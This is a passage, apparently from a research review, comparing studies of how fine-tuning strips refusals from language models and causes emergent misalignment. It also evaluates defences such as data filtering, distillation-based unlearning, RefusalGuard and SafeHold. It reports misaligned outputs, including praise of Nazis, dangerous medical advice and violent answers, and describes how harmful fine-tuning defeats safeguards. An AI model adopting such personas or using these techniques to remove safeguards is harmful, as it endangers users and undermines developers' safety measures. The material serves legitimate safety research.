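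Ji and colleagues' evidence that models generally tend to drift back towards their earlier training has the same limit. A model that returns easily to its earlier behaviour may have kept that behaviour as a rare answer, or it may only have weights close to the earlier ones. Ji and colleagues can't tell which from their experiments, because they did not sample the trained models for rare answers before training them back.

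After harmful fine-tuning, a model can keep the information needed to recognise a harmful request even though that information no longer reliably leads to a refusal. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), three models complied with most harmful requests after such fine-tuning. A simple classifier trained on each model's activations learned to tell 300 harmful requests from 300 harmless ones. In the later layers, it scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 97% of the time, about as often as before fine-tuning.

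This could explain why Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to restore refusals, since the training would only have had to repair a connection without teaching the model what harm is. It fits selection less well, at least if selection means replacing one complete mechanism with another. Still, a classifier can succeed by detecting differences in topic or wording rather than harm. The researchers also trained a new classifier for each model, so their results don't show that the information kept the same form.

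### How the training method affects what survives

Most of these studies examine one training method and draw conclusions about training in general. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two, and found that supervised fine-tuning changed a model's inherited structure much more than DPO did. The study covered repetition, in which a model gets stuck in a loop, and sycophancy, in which it agrees with whatever the user believes. Neither is harmful compliance, but the study's question was close to whether fine-tuning selects existing behaviour or creates new behaviour.

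For each behaviour, they picked out a few dozen neurons whose activity predicted it and found the main directions in which that activity varied. They describe the chance p that the model shows the behaviour as approximately

p = σ(β · (z + τ)), with z = Uᵀφ.

Here φ is the activity of the chosen neurons and U is the set of directions, so z gives the model's position along those directions. β and τ determine how strongly that position affects the answer, and σ turns the result into a probability. Training can change p by changing U, which Wang, Yang and colleagues call rewriting. It can also keep U fixed and change z, β or τ, which they call reweighting. Inside a model, rewriting would roughly correspond to creating a behaviour, and reweighting to selecting an existing one.

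They trained Llama 3.1 8B to show more or less of each behaviour and measured how far U had moved from the base model's version. They measured overlap as the average squared cosine of the angles between the old and new directions. This average is 1 if the old and new directions span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular.

| Training from the base model | Average overlap | Average angle |
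|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.745 | 25° |
| DPO | 0.939 | 8° |

When DPO followed supervised fine-tuning, the overlap stayed between about 0.60 and 0.72, so DPO did not restore the original structure. This order matters because developers often follow supervised fine-tuning with some form of preference training or reinforcement learning.

However, DPO may have preserved more because it changed behaviour less. On one measure, the models that Wang, Yang and colleagues trained to be more sycophantic scored 0.89 after supervised fine-tuning, and those trained to be less sycophantic scored 0.44. After DPO, the scores were 0.37 and 0.34. The pattern for repetition was similar, and on one of its two measures the DPO model trained to repeat more scored slightly lower than the one trained to repeat less. A fairer test would compare the methods after they had changed behaviour by the same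 amount. Wang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell what caused the remaining change in behaviour just from the fact that the directions stayed the same.

They also say their conclusion is about reward optimisation. But DPO trains a model on supplied pairs of answers, not on its own fresh samples, so the result can't show whether reinforcement learning preserves inherited structure.

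Du and colleagues' results on refusal do not show the same contrast. They tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose only training after pretraining was supervised fine-tuning, and the base model's refusal direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests. The same direction made Meta's own safety-trained version, which had been through every stage of later training, refuse only 8%. Supervised fine-tuning apparently left the model more responsive to that direction than the full process did. However, the two versions also learned from different data, so the training method may not explain the difference.

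The distinction still matters for lost refusals, because nearly all the experiments that measured them used supervised fine-tuning. If that method often rewrites a model's internal structure, even a behaviour that was common in the base model may return through a different mechanism. Its prevalence before fine-tuning would show that the model could once comply, but not that fine-tuning restored the same mechanism.

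## Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

A model can learn to comply with harmful requests by imitating examples of harmful answers. Emergent misalignment is harder to explain, because the model misbehaves in ways that none of its training examples showed. Selection looks like a natural explanation, since if the examples didn't contain the behaviour, the model may already have had it.

### Training on insecure code

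Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples. In each example, a user asked for ordinary code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

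Neither of two control datasets made models broadly misaligned. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Betley and colleagues suggested that the second dataset did not have this effect because an assistant could give those answers without any bad intention.

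The size of the effect depends heavily on the test questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions they fixed in advance.

Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusals because most of the prompts used to test for it don't request anything harmful. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, had models finish sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model fine-tuned on secure code wrote "end the friendship", but the same model fine-tuned on insecure code instead described hunting the person down with a gun.

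Betley and colleagues also tested "jailbroken" models, fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The blogger yongzx, in *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, reports that the insecure-code models refused harmful requests more often than the jailbroken models but were more unsafe overall, when tests of lying about facts and acting unethically to gain rewards were included. A model can therefore become broadly misaligned and still refuse harmful requests more often than a jailbroken model, though not necessarily as often as the original GPT-4o.

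The contrast is less clear on open-ended questions. A reader commenting on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) points out that, on questions fixed in advance, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 5.7% of the time and the jailbroken model 5.2%.

### How a rare persona could take over

Wang et al., a team at OpenAI, explain the effect as the strengthening of personas that the model already has. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, call this "assistant-persona reweighting". The argument has four premises:

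1. Pretraining teaches the model many personas, including malicious ones.
2. The narrow training data are more probable under a malicious persona than under a careful one.
3. Training raises the weight of the persona that makes the data more probable, because this lowers the training loss.
4. The malicious persona also behaves badly on other topics.

A small calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model's answers come from a careful assistant with a weight of 99% or a malicious one with a weight of 1%. When a user asks for ordinary code, the malicious assistant writes insecure code 50% of the time and the careful one 10% of the time, by mistake. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses, gives

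new odds = old odds × P(example | malicious) / P(example | careful).

Each insecure example multiplies the odds of the malicious persona by 0.5/0.1, or 5. The odds start at 1 to 99, and three insecure examples raise them to 125 to 99, which gives the malicious persona a weight of 56%. A secure example multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. If a teacher asks for insecure code, both personas are equally likely to supply it, so the odds don't change.

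| Training data | Weight after 1 example | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.8% | 56% | 97% |
| Secure code | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Insecure code for a class | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The calculation reproduces the pattern Betley and colleagues found with their two control datasets. It also explains why the effect is broad, since a single change in weight alters the answers on every topic where the two personas differ.

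However, as with supplied examples in general, a rapid takeover is weak evidence of how common the persona was beforehand. A persona that began at one in a million would pass 50% after nine insecure examples, compared with three for one that began at 1%.

The calculation also predicts far too large an effect. After 6,000 examples, the malicious persona should have a weight of nearly 100%, but Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers only 6% to 20% of the time. One reason may be that a malicious character behaves well most of the time. Another likely reason is that supplied examples change the model less as it learns to predict them, so their effects don't accumulate as independent evidence would.

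### Evidence for existing personas

Wang et al. looked for personas inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can try to interpret. They trained it on the model's activations on pretraining text, then identified features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. They narrowed 2.1 million features to ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, the "toxic persona" feature mentioned earlier, responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others responded to sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

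When Wang et al. mixed bad examples with good ones, the feature became substantially more active with only 5% bad examples. Misaligned answers didn't appear until the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. This resembles a drug-resistant HIV variant that is spreading but still too rare to detect, although the feature's activity doesn't measure how often the model gives harmful answers.

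Reinforcement learning also produced broad misbehaviour. Wang et al. rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning, for giving incorrect advice. In its reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as another character, such as a "bad boy persona". A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example, so Wang et al. suggest that the training drew on something already present in the model. The effect was stronger in a "helpful-only" version, which had no safety training, whereas after supervised fine-tuning the versions with and without safety training misbehaved about equally. Wang et al. suspect that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own answers, as we would expect if rewards can reinforce only what the model produces.

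Smaller models can also show the effect, but the training data matter. Turner and colleagues fine-tuned nine models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports. All nine became misaligned to some degree, and the worst gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein used insecure code instead, and only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became reliably more misaligned than versions trained on secure code. A commenter on Turner and colleagues' post argues that going from bad medical advice to bad relationship advice is a much smaller step than going from insecure code to either. Turner and colleagues reply that it is still a big step from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting that a user murder their husband.

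Persona vectors, such as the direction for "evil" in OLMo-3, are another way to track the change. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes earlier work that found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along such a vector and how strongly the model then showed the trait. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), activations recorded before the narrow fine-tuning predicted how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. The model's state before fine-tuning therefore affects where misbehaviour appears, but this doesn't show that the model was already misbehaving.

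Nadaf provides the most direct test of whether a persona-like structure exists before training. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5 14B identical answers after a description of the speaker as either reckless or careful. Because the answers were the same, differences in the model's activations over them reflected the described speaker. Nadaf used these differences to define a small set of directions, and fixed them before any harmful fine-tuning.

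Nadaf then removed those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the chosen directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But removing the chosen directions during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data. Nadaf may therefore have removed the model's ability to play any bad character, which would make the lack of broad misbehaviour less surprising.

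### Reversal by a little further training

Fine-tuning can remove emergent misalignment as quickly as it produces it. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

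This is hard to reconcile with a literal Bayesian update. With the numbers in the example above, 2.7 secure examples cancel one insecure example. If all 6,000 insecure examples had counted in full, cancelling them would have taken more than 16,000 secure ones. Evidently the model's training examples don't all count equally.

A misaligned model recovers quickly when trained on secure code, which suggests that its well-behaved persona never went away, just as reversion in HIV suggests that the original virus persisted. The recovery is much weaker evidence about whether the malicious persona existed before the training on insecure code, which must be true if selection explains the misbehaviour. The comparison is also imperfect because training on secure code actively favours good behaviour, whereas stopping a drug only removes a selection pressure.

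The reversal may also be incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned misaligned GPT-4o models on 10,000 examples of ordinary, helpful conversation, and misaligned answers to the usual questions fell almost to zero. But when the instructions asked for answers in a format that resembled code, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in that format.

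### Rival explanations

Three other explanations account for the same basic finding without a malicious persona that was waiting to be selected.

| Explanation | What training does | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Persona selection | Makes an existing bad character more common | The misbehaviour fits a coherent character, and the model can still play other characters as before |
| An easy general direction | Makes one broad change because it fits the data more cheaply than a narrow one | Breadth depends on the training method, and a less restricted method may learn the task alone |
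| Damage to the assistant role | Weakens the assistant without favouring a particular replacement | The model plays all characters less consistently |
| Loss of safety training | Returns the model to how it behaved before that training | A model without safety training is already broadly misaligned, and bad data make it little worse |

Wang et al.'s helpful-only version of GPT-4o is strong evidence against the last explanation. It had learned to answer every request, and before further fine-tuning it gave misaligned answers to 7% of the test questions, all in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning on bad advice then made it about as broadly misaligned as it made the safety-trained version. So a lack of safety training was not enough to cause broad misbehaviour, and a model with no safety training to lose could still develop it.

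Schreiber and Goldstein favour a related idea, that emergent misalignment erodes whatever alignment a model has. In their experiments, models that started out better aligned deteriorated more (a correlation of −0.60 between initial alignment and the change). But these models also had more alignment to lose, and Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that these models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, measured both erosion and the strengthening of a persona in the same models. Movement back towards the base model was large but not specific to emergent misalignment, while movement along the persona direction was specific to it. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, so the two measurements probably tracked different things.

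The idea of an easy general direction has better support. Turner and colleagues produced misaligned answers up to 21.5% of the time with a single rank-1 adapter, a very small addition to one layer of a model. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5 32B on insecure code, 3.4% of answers were misaligned with LoRA, compared with 0.3% when they trained all the weights. They argue that LoRA uses the persona as a shortcut because it can change little in the model, while training all the weights doesn't need that shortcut. But training all the weights doesn't always keep misalignment low. Turner and colleagues trained another Qwen model this way on bad advice and got misaligned answers up to 36% of the time.

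This explanation doesn't necessarily conflict with persona selection, since pretraining may have made the direction easy to learn by building a persona there. The two explanations differ over what happens if developers block the direction. Under persona selection, blocking it should prevent the misbehaviour, as it did in Nadaf's experiment. But when Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the persona direction during training on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. They think the training compensated for the steering. Steering away from a direction differs from removing it, so the results don't flatly contradict each other, but they show that acting against the persona direction during training doesn't always prevent misbehaviour.

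Nadaf's fine-tuning runs also fit poorly with the Bayesian explanation. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while models trained on the same code presented as educational did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The Bayesian explanation predicts the reverse. The first training step on insecure code did push models slightly harder towards misaligned answers than the first step on the educational version. But a step on ordinary harmless conversation pushed harder than either, so most of the initial push from insecure code had nothing to do with malice.

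Several studies from 2026 suggest that damage to the assistant role contributes to broad misbehaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception and manipulation but also suppressed features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Costa and Vicente had models answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different characters. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%. Across four families of models, the consistency of repeated answers fell by 75%. The models did about as well as before on a general knowledge test, so they had not simply become less capable.

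If training had only replaced the assistant with a villain, the other characters should have answered much as before. However, fine-tuning on secure code caused much of the same damage, raising extreme ratings to 48% in GPT-4o and reducing consistency by 60% across the four families, so damage to the model's characters is partly a side effect of fine-tuning in general. Nadaf's experiment also suggests that this damage isn't the main cause of the misbehaviour. The directions that Nadaf removed overlapped considerably with the direction that represents the assistant role, but removing only the part that didn't overlap still prevented all misaligned answers.

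Fine-tuning on harmful data does not always produce a consistent persona. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the models that behaved badly described themselves as misaligned, while others described themselves as aligned. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 13 datasets and found that models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. Persona selection could plausibly explain these results if pretraining supplies many bad characters, including deceptive ones that would claim to be good. But with enough characters to choose from, the explanation could fit almost any pattern of misbehaviour.

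Domingues and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet test the explanations against one another, because each rests on different models, data and training methods.

### Whether a feature is already a variant

A feature found before the harmful fine-tuning shows that the model can represent a malicious character. A model needs this ability to predict a villain's lines in a novel, and can have it without ever answering users as a villain would. The malicious persona would be a latent variant of the assistant only if the assistant adopted it occasionally, or under some conditions, before that fine-tuning.

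Nadaf sampled the original Qwen model 400 times on the eight usual questions and found no misaligned answers. By the 3/n rule, this puts the average prevalence of misaligned answers below about 0.75%. Such a test could easily have missed the malicious persona in the Bayesian example, since even a persona with a weight of 1% won't give a misaligned answer every time.

Pretraining probably supplied much of the material for the persona directions. Nadaf extracted them from a model that had already had its assistant training, so they could have come from that stage. But Drake and Eberstadt took a persona direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. This produced misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with 1.1% for random directions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that directions from very early in pretraining still work in a finished assistant.

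Fine-tuning may add the connection between that material and the assistant. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on human-written documents that activated the misaligned persona features did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning them on the same content rewritten as questions and answers did. If training only needed to make an existing bad persona more common, the original documents should have worked too. They may have strengthened the character in stories without making the assistant behave like it.

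Fine-tuning can also link the malicious character to a new cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation. The resulting model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under normal conditions, but 25% of the time when asked to answer in a code-like format. The original model showed no link between code and malice, so the training created that link, even if the malicious character came from pretraining.

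Wang et al. describe one case in which researchers observed the harmful behaviour itself before fine-tuning, whereas in most work on emergent misalignment they have observed only a feature that can produce it. Before fine-tuning, some of the misaligned answers from the helpful-only GPT-4o suggested suicide to vulnerable users who had not raised the subject. Fine-tuning on harmless text written by people made such answers more common.

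## Preventing the loss: fewer variants or a smaller advantage

The nevirapine treatments lower the risk of resistance from existing variants in two ways. Giving zidovudine first reduces B, the number of resistant copies, and adding other drugs reduces P, each copy's chance of establishing itself. A developer who wants a model to keep refusing harmful requests can similarly remove the harmful behaviour before fine-tuning or reduce the advantage that complying has during fine-tuning.

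The next table applies Pennings's formulas for three-drug therapy to a patient who starts with exactly two resistant copies.

| | Risk from existing copies | Risk from a year of new mutations |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Half as many copies (B = 1) | 3.4% | 3.6% |
| No copies (B = 0) | 0% | 3.6% |
| Half the chance per copy (P = 1.7%) | 3.4% | 1.8% |

Removing copies does not prevent new mutations, whereas halving P halves both risks. Experiments that remove a behaviour can therefore help distinguish selection from creation. If the behaviour still appears after researchers remove every trace of it, training must have created it. Experiments that reduce the advantage of complying are less informative, because this defence should work whether training selected the compliance or created it.

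Making harmful answers rarer, the mildest kind of removal, probably gives little protection against supervised fine-tuning, which can quickly make even a very rare behaviour common. Guo and colleagues' extra refusal training often failed to prevent the loss. More thorough methods try to remove the knowledge or the mechanism behind a behaviour.

### Filtering knowledge out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Its stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the documents used in the main stage of training. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general ability. The researchers then trained them on text about the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, and the models were still substantially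 resistant to learning it. Safeguards that developers add after the first stage of training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

Comparing filtering with one of those later safeguards, circuit breaking, is more useful for telling selection from creation. Circuit breaking leaves the knowledge in the training data, then trains the model to scramble its own processing of the subject. When the researchers fine-tuned both kinds of model on harmless Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. Since the filtered models learned nothing relevant from that text, the knowledge that returned in the other models had probably been in their weights all along. This is good evidence that harmless fine-tuning can bring back something a model already had. However, the experiment only showed this for knowledge. It could not measure refusals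 because these models had not been trained as assistants.

The tests were also multiple-choice, and some questions could be answered without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Even so, when they trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about the subject, scores often rose. They suspect the documents helped the models exploit clues in the questions. A small rise in score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned or regained knowledge.

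### Identical answers from different weights

Filtering requires a developer to search the whole training set and train a new model. Unlearning takes less work because it trains an existing model to lose an ability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether such training removes the ability or only hides it.

They trained a small model, with 100 million weights, on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities, on both Korean and English text, until the two gave nearly identical outputs. When they trained both on Korean for 500 steps, the model that had earlier been trained on Korean learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean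 about as slowly as the English-only model. The researchers found the same pattern with multiplication and division in place of Korean.

Prevalence cannot easily explain this result. The two models assigned almost the same probability to every token, so any behaviour would be almost equally prevalent in both, and repeated sampling would hardly tell them apart. One still regained the ability much faster, because its weights retained something that didn't appear in its outputs. A developer who follows the selection view and counts rare answers before fine-tuning could miss such an ability completely. It resembles HIV's dormant reservoir more than the resistant virus a laboratory finds in the blood. However, the outputs did not match perfectly, and tiny differences might have contributed to the faster relearning.

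Lee and colleagues therefore combined unlearning with distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one. They applied three unlearning methods and distilled each unlearned model into a new one that started with random weights. The new models relearned the missing skills more slowly than the unlearned models did, and in some cases almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data.

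Starting again from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old weights only partly before distillation:

θ_new = (1 − α)·θ_old + α·β·N.

Here N is a set of random numbers, β sets their size, and α sets how much of the old weights to replace. Larger values of α made relearning slower but required more training to repair the damage. For Korean, robustness rose roughly linearly with compute. The strongest setting was about as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much compute. We would expect this gradual effect if the old weights held a remnant of the ability and destroying more of them left less of it.

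The method worked less well on a larger model, Google's Gemma 2 2B. It again slowed the return of the knowledge the researchers had tried to remove, but the model's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell by about 5%. Other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they used too little data for the distillation, only 0.015% as much as in the model's original training.

### What a slow return would mean

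Results like these suggest a way to measure how much selection and creation each contribute. If removing a behaviour before fine-tuning keeps light training from producing it, but heavy training restores it, then both selection and creation operate, and the amount of training needed measures their balance. Light training is enough to strengthen a behaviour that is already present, even as a remnant, but heavy training can also create one that is absent.

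Hermisson and Pennings's waiting time, which is 1.6 years for three-drug therapy, compares new mutations with existing copies in the same way. The equivalent for a language model is how much training a model without the behaviour needs to reach the level that an otherwise identical model with the behaviour reaches after light training. If the model without it needs 5,000 steps and the model with it needs 50, existing variants explain nearly all of what happens in a short fine-tuning run, even though longer training would eventually create the same behaviour without them.

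The inference depends on three conditions:

- The removal has to be complete. If a filter misses a few documents, heavy training may only be strengthening what they left behind.
- The removal must not take away other things the model needs for learning. A model that has read very little about viruses will learn anything about viruses slowly, including facts that no model knew beforehand.
- Both models need the same data and training settings, because a training step has no standard size. A higher learning rate can do in 50 steps what a lower one does in 500.

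*Deep Ignorance* may not meet the second condition, because its filter also removed a good deal of ordinary biology. The Korean experiment comes closer to meeting all three conditions, but it concerns a language skill. To apply the test to lost refusals, researchers would have to remove a model's disposition to comply, which is much harder than removing a subject.

### Why a disposition is harder to remove

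*Deep Ignorance* reports that filtering worked much less well for dispositions. *Safety Pretraining* had filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of its models' training data, but *Deep Ignorance* found that these models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

The researchers suggest that the difference depends on how specific the missing knowledge or behaviour is. A scientific fact appears in a small share of documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of them, and later training must then supply the fact. Attempting to comply with a harmful request requires no particular fact. A model learns to answer requests from millions of harmless examples, and it uses the same habit to answer harmful ones. A filter for harmful text can't remove this habit, and a developer wouldn't want to remove it, because the assistant needs it to answer harmless requests.

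This result counts against the idea that harmful compliance comes mainly from harmful documents in a model's early training. If it did, filtering out those documents should have given more consistent protection. The result fits better with a general habit of answering, which safety training suppresses for some requests. The loss of refusal is then selection if we count that general habit as the variant, and creation if we don't.

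Removing bad examples from training data can make later correction harder. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table compares the version trained only on clean text with the version whose training data was 10% toxic. Scores run from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more toxic answers.

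| Correction | Clean data only | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering of activations | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The model trained with toxic data was worse before correction and better after every kind of correction, though only slightly after supervised fine-tuning. The ordering was the same on a second set of prompts. Larger shares of toxic data brought less benefit, and the best share would probably differ for other models.

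Li and colleagues explain this by how distinctly a model represents toxicity. They define the entanglement of a feature i as

max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j,

where v is a feature's direction in the activations, with length 1. An entanglement near 1 means that the feature nearly shares a direction with another one, so suppressing it also disturbs the other. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, the entanglement of a rare pattern fell as the model saw more examples of it. In the Olmo models, simple classifiers could also identify toxic text from the activations more accurately when the training data had included 4chan.

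HIV offers no parallel, since extra resistant copies never make a patient easier to treat. In language models, how common a behaviour is after one training stage can evidently be a poor guide to how common it will be after the next. But Li and colleagues didn't fine-tune the corrected models again to see whether the toxicity came back, and a distinct direction that makes toxicity easy to suppress might also make it easy to restore.

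### Penalising changes to refusal

The second option leaves the harmful behaviour alone and changes the fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* first identifies a small set of directions in a model's activations that are linked to refusal. It then freezes the model's weights and fine-tunes by learning small edits to the activations. Let h be the activations before an edit, h̃ the activations after it, and R the operation that keeps only the part along the refusal directions. Training minimises

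task loss + λ·‖R(h̃ − h)‖².

The second term penalises only edits along the refusal directions. A change that makes the model comply may still fit the training data better, but the penalty offsets some of that gain. In this sense, λ reduces the selective advantage of complying.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary LoRA training and with RefusalGuard. The ranges cover three sets of harmful requests. Accuracy is measured on the task in the training data, except in the first row, where it is measured on school maths problems.

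| Training data | Harmful compliance, LoRA | Harmful compliance, RefusalGuard | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 69–75% | 1–2% | 76% | 67% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 34–39% | 4–5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 33–38% | 4–5% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| General instructions (OpenOrca) | 35–40% | 5–6% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

After the harmful training, harmful compliance was 22% to 27% with circuit breaking and 11% to 15% with RepBend, another method that works on activations. Both methods preserved more accuracy on maths than RefusalGuard did.

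The very low rates for RefusalGuard are hard to reconcile with another score in the same study. After training on the ten harmful examples, the protected Llama model refused at least 98% of harmful requests, yet 21% to 33% of its answers received the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating, which a refusal should hardly ever receive. With LoRA, 66% to 69% of answers were rated that harmful, so by this measure RefusalGuard reduced serious harm by a half to two thirds, much less than the table suggests.

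Comparing LoRA with RefusalGuard also mixes two changes, because LoRA trains extra weights while RefusalGuard edits activations. *RefusalGuard* separates them by varying only λ, the strength of the penalty. Llama's harmful compliance started at 7% and rose to 41% with no penalty, but only to 12% when λ was 0.1, and it stayed at 7% when λ was 0.5. The usefulness score was 78.1% with no penalty, 77.2% when λ was 0.1 and 74.9% when λ was 0.5.

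The results for ordinary data give some evidence about selection, although this kind of defence usually can't separate the two sources. If learning maths or medicine had depended on the changes that weaken refusal, blocking those changes should have made the tasks much harder to learn, but accuracy was only about 2 points lower. Harmful compliance therefore seems to have given the model little advantage on these tasks, and its rise looks more like a side effect of training than something the data selected. Kim and colleagues' gentler training settings, which preserved refusals with little loss of usefulness, support the same conclusion.

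### Training refusal alongside harmful answers

The penalty in RefusalGuard discourages changes to refusal. SafeHold, the defence described in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, goes further and trains the model to refuse while it learns from harmful data. The company running the fine-tuning chooses eight harmful requests and one refusal message in advance, and every update then minimises

loss on the user's data + 0.6·(anchoring loss) + 1.0·(refusal loss).

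The anchoring loss measures how far the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer have moved from the original model's on the eight requests. The refusal loss is lower when the model assigns more probability to every token of the refusal message.

The researchers fine-tuned five models, each with 3 to 8 billion weights, on 300 harmful examples for 600 updates, then tested them on requests for malicious code. On average, the models complied with 95% of the requests without a defence, 23% with SafeHold, and between 47% and 94% with five other defences. Before fine-tuning, they had complied with 52%, so SafeHold did more than preserve their existing refusals.

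Longer training also strengthened the defence. Average compliance fell from 36% after 300 updates to 23% after 600, although the models had by then seen every harmful example twice. In evolutionary terms, the combined training favoured refusal on these tests, rather than only reducing the advantage of complying. SafeHold's success is therefore poor evidence about where the harmful compliance came from, because refusal training should reduce compliance whatever its origin.

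Harmful fine-tuning evidently changed what followed a refusal as well as how answers began. Of 100 requests for which a model fine-tuned on harmful data had at least a 60% chance of opening with a refusal, 74 still led to harmful content after the refusal. This contradicts the simple account of shallow safety training, which assumed that answers opening with a refusal never turned harmful, so protecting the first token should be enough. Accordingly, anchoring the first token alone left average compliance at 72%, compared with 43% for the refusal loss alone and 23% for the two together. If the original model almost never refused and then complied in the same answer, training may have created this combination.

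SafeHold did not obviously make the models less useful. The protected models solved 48% of a set of programming problems, compared with 42% for the original models and 38% for the undefended ones, and they refused only 2.7% of harmless requests. SafeHold requires more computing, however, because each update processes eight safety prompts along with one example from the user.

The result also depends heavily on the weight given to the refusal loss. Halving it raises average compliance from 23% to 49%, slightly above the level with the best competing defence, and doubling it raises compliance to 38%. The researchers measured these effects on the same requests as in the main comparison, so compliance may be higher than 23% for a new model or a new kind of harmful data.

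### Training beneficial traits first

A developer may also be able to make good behaviour persist through later fine-tuning that it doesn't control. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, describes an attempt at OpenAI to do this by rewarding traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Conversations that tested these traits made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data. On 44 of 53 tests of alignment and related behaviour, the resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning.

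They did test whether the improvement persisted under later training. They fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice and did the same to a model that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Test | No reinforcement learning | Beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
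| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | 0.27 | 0.16 |

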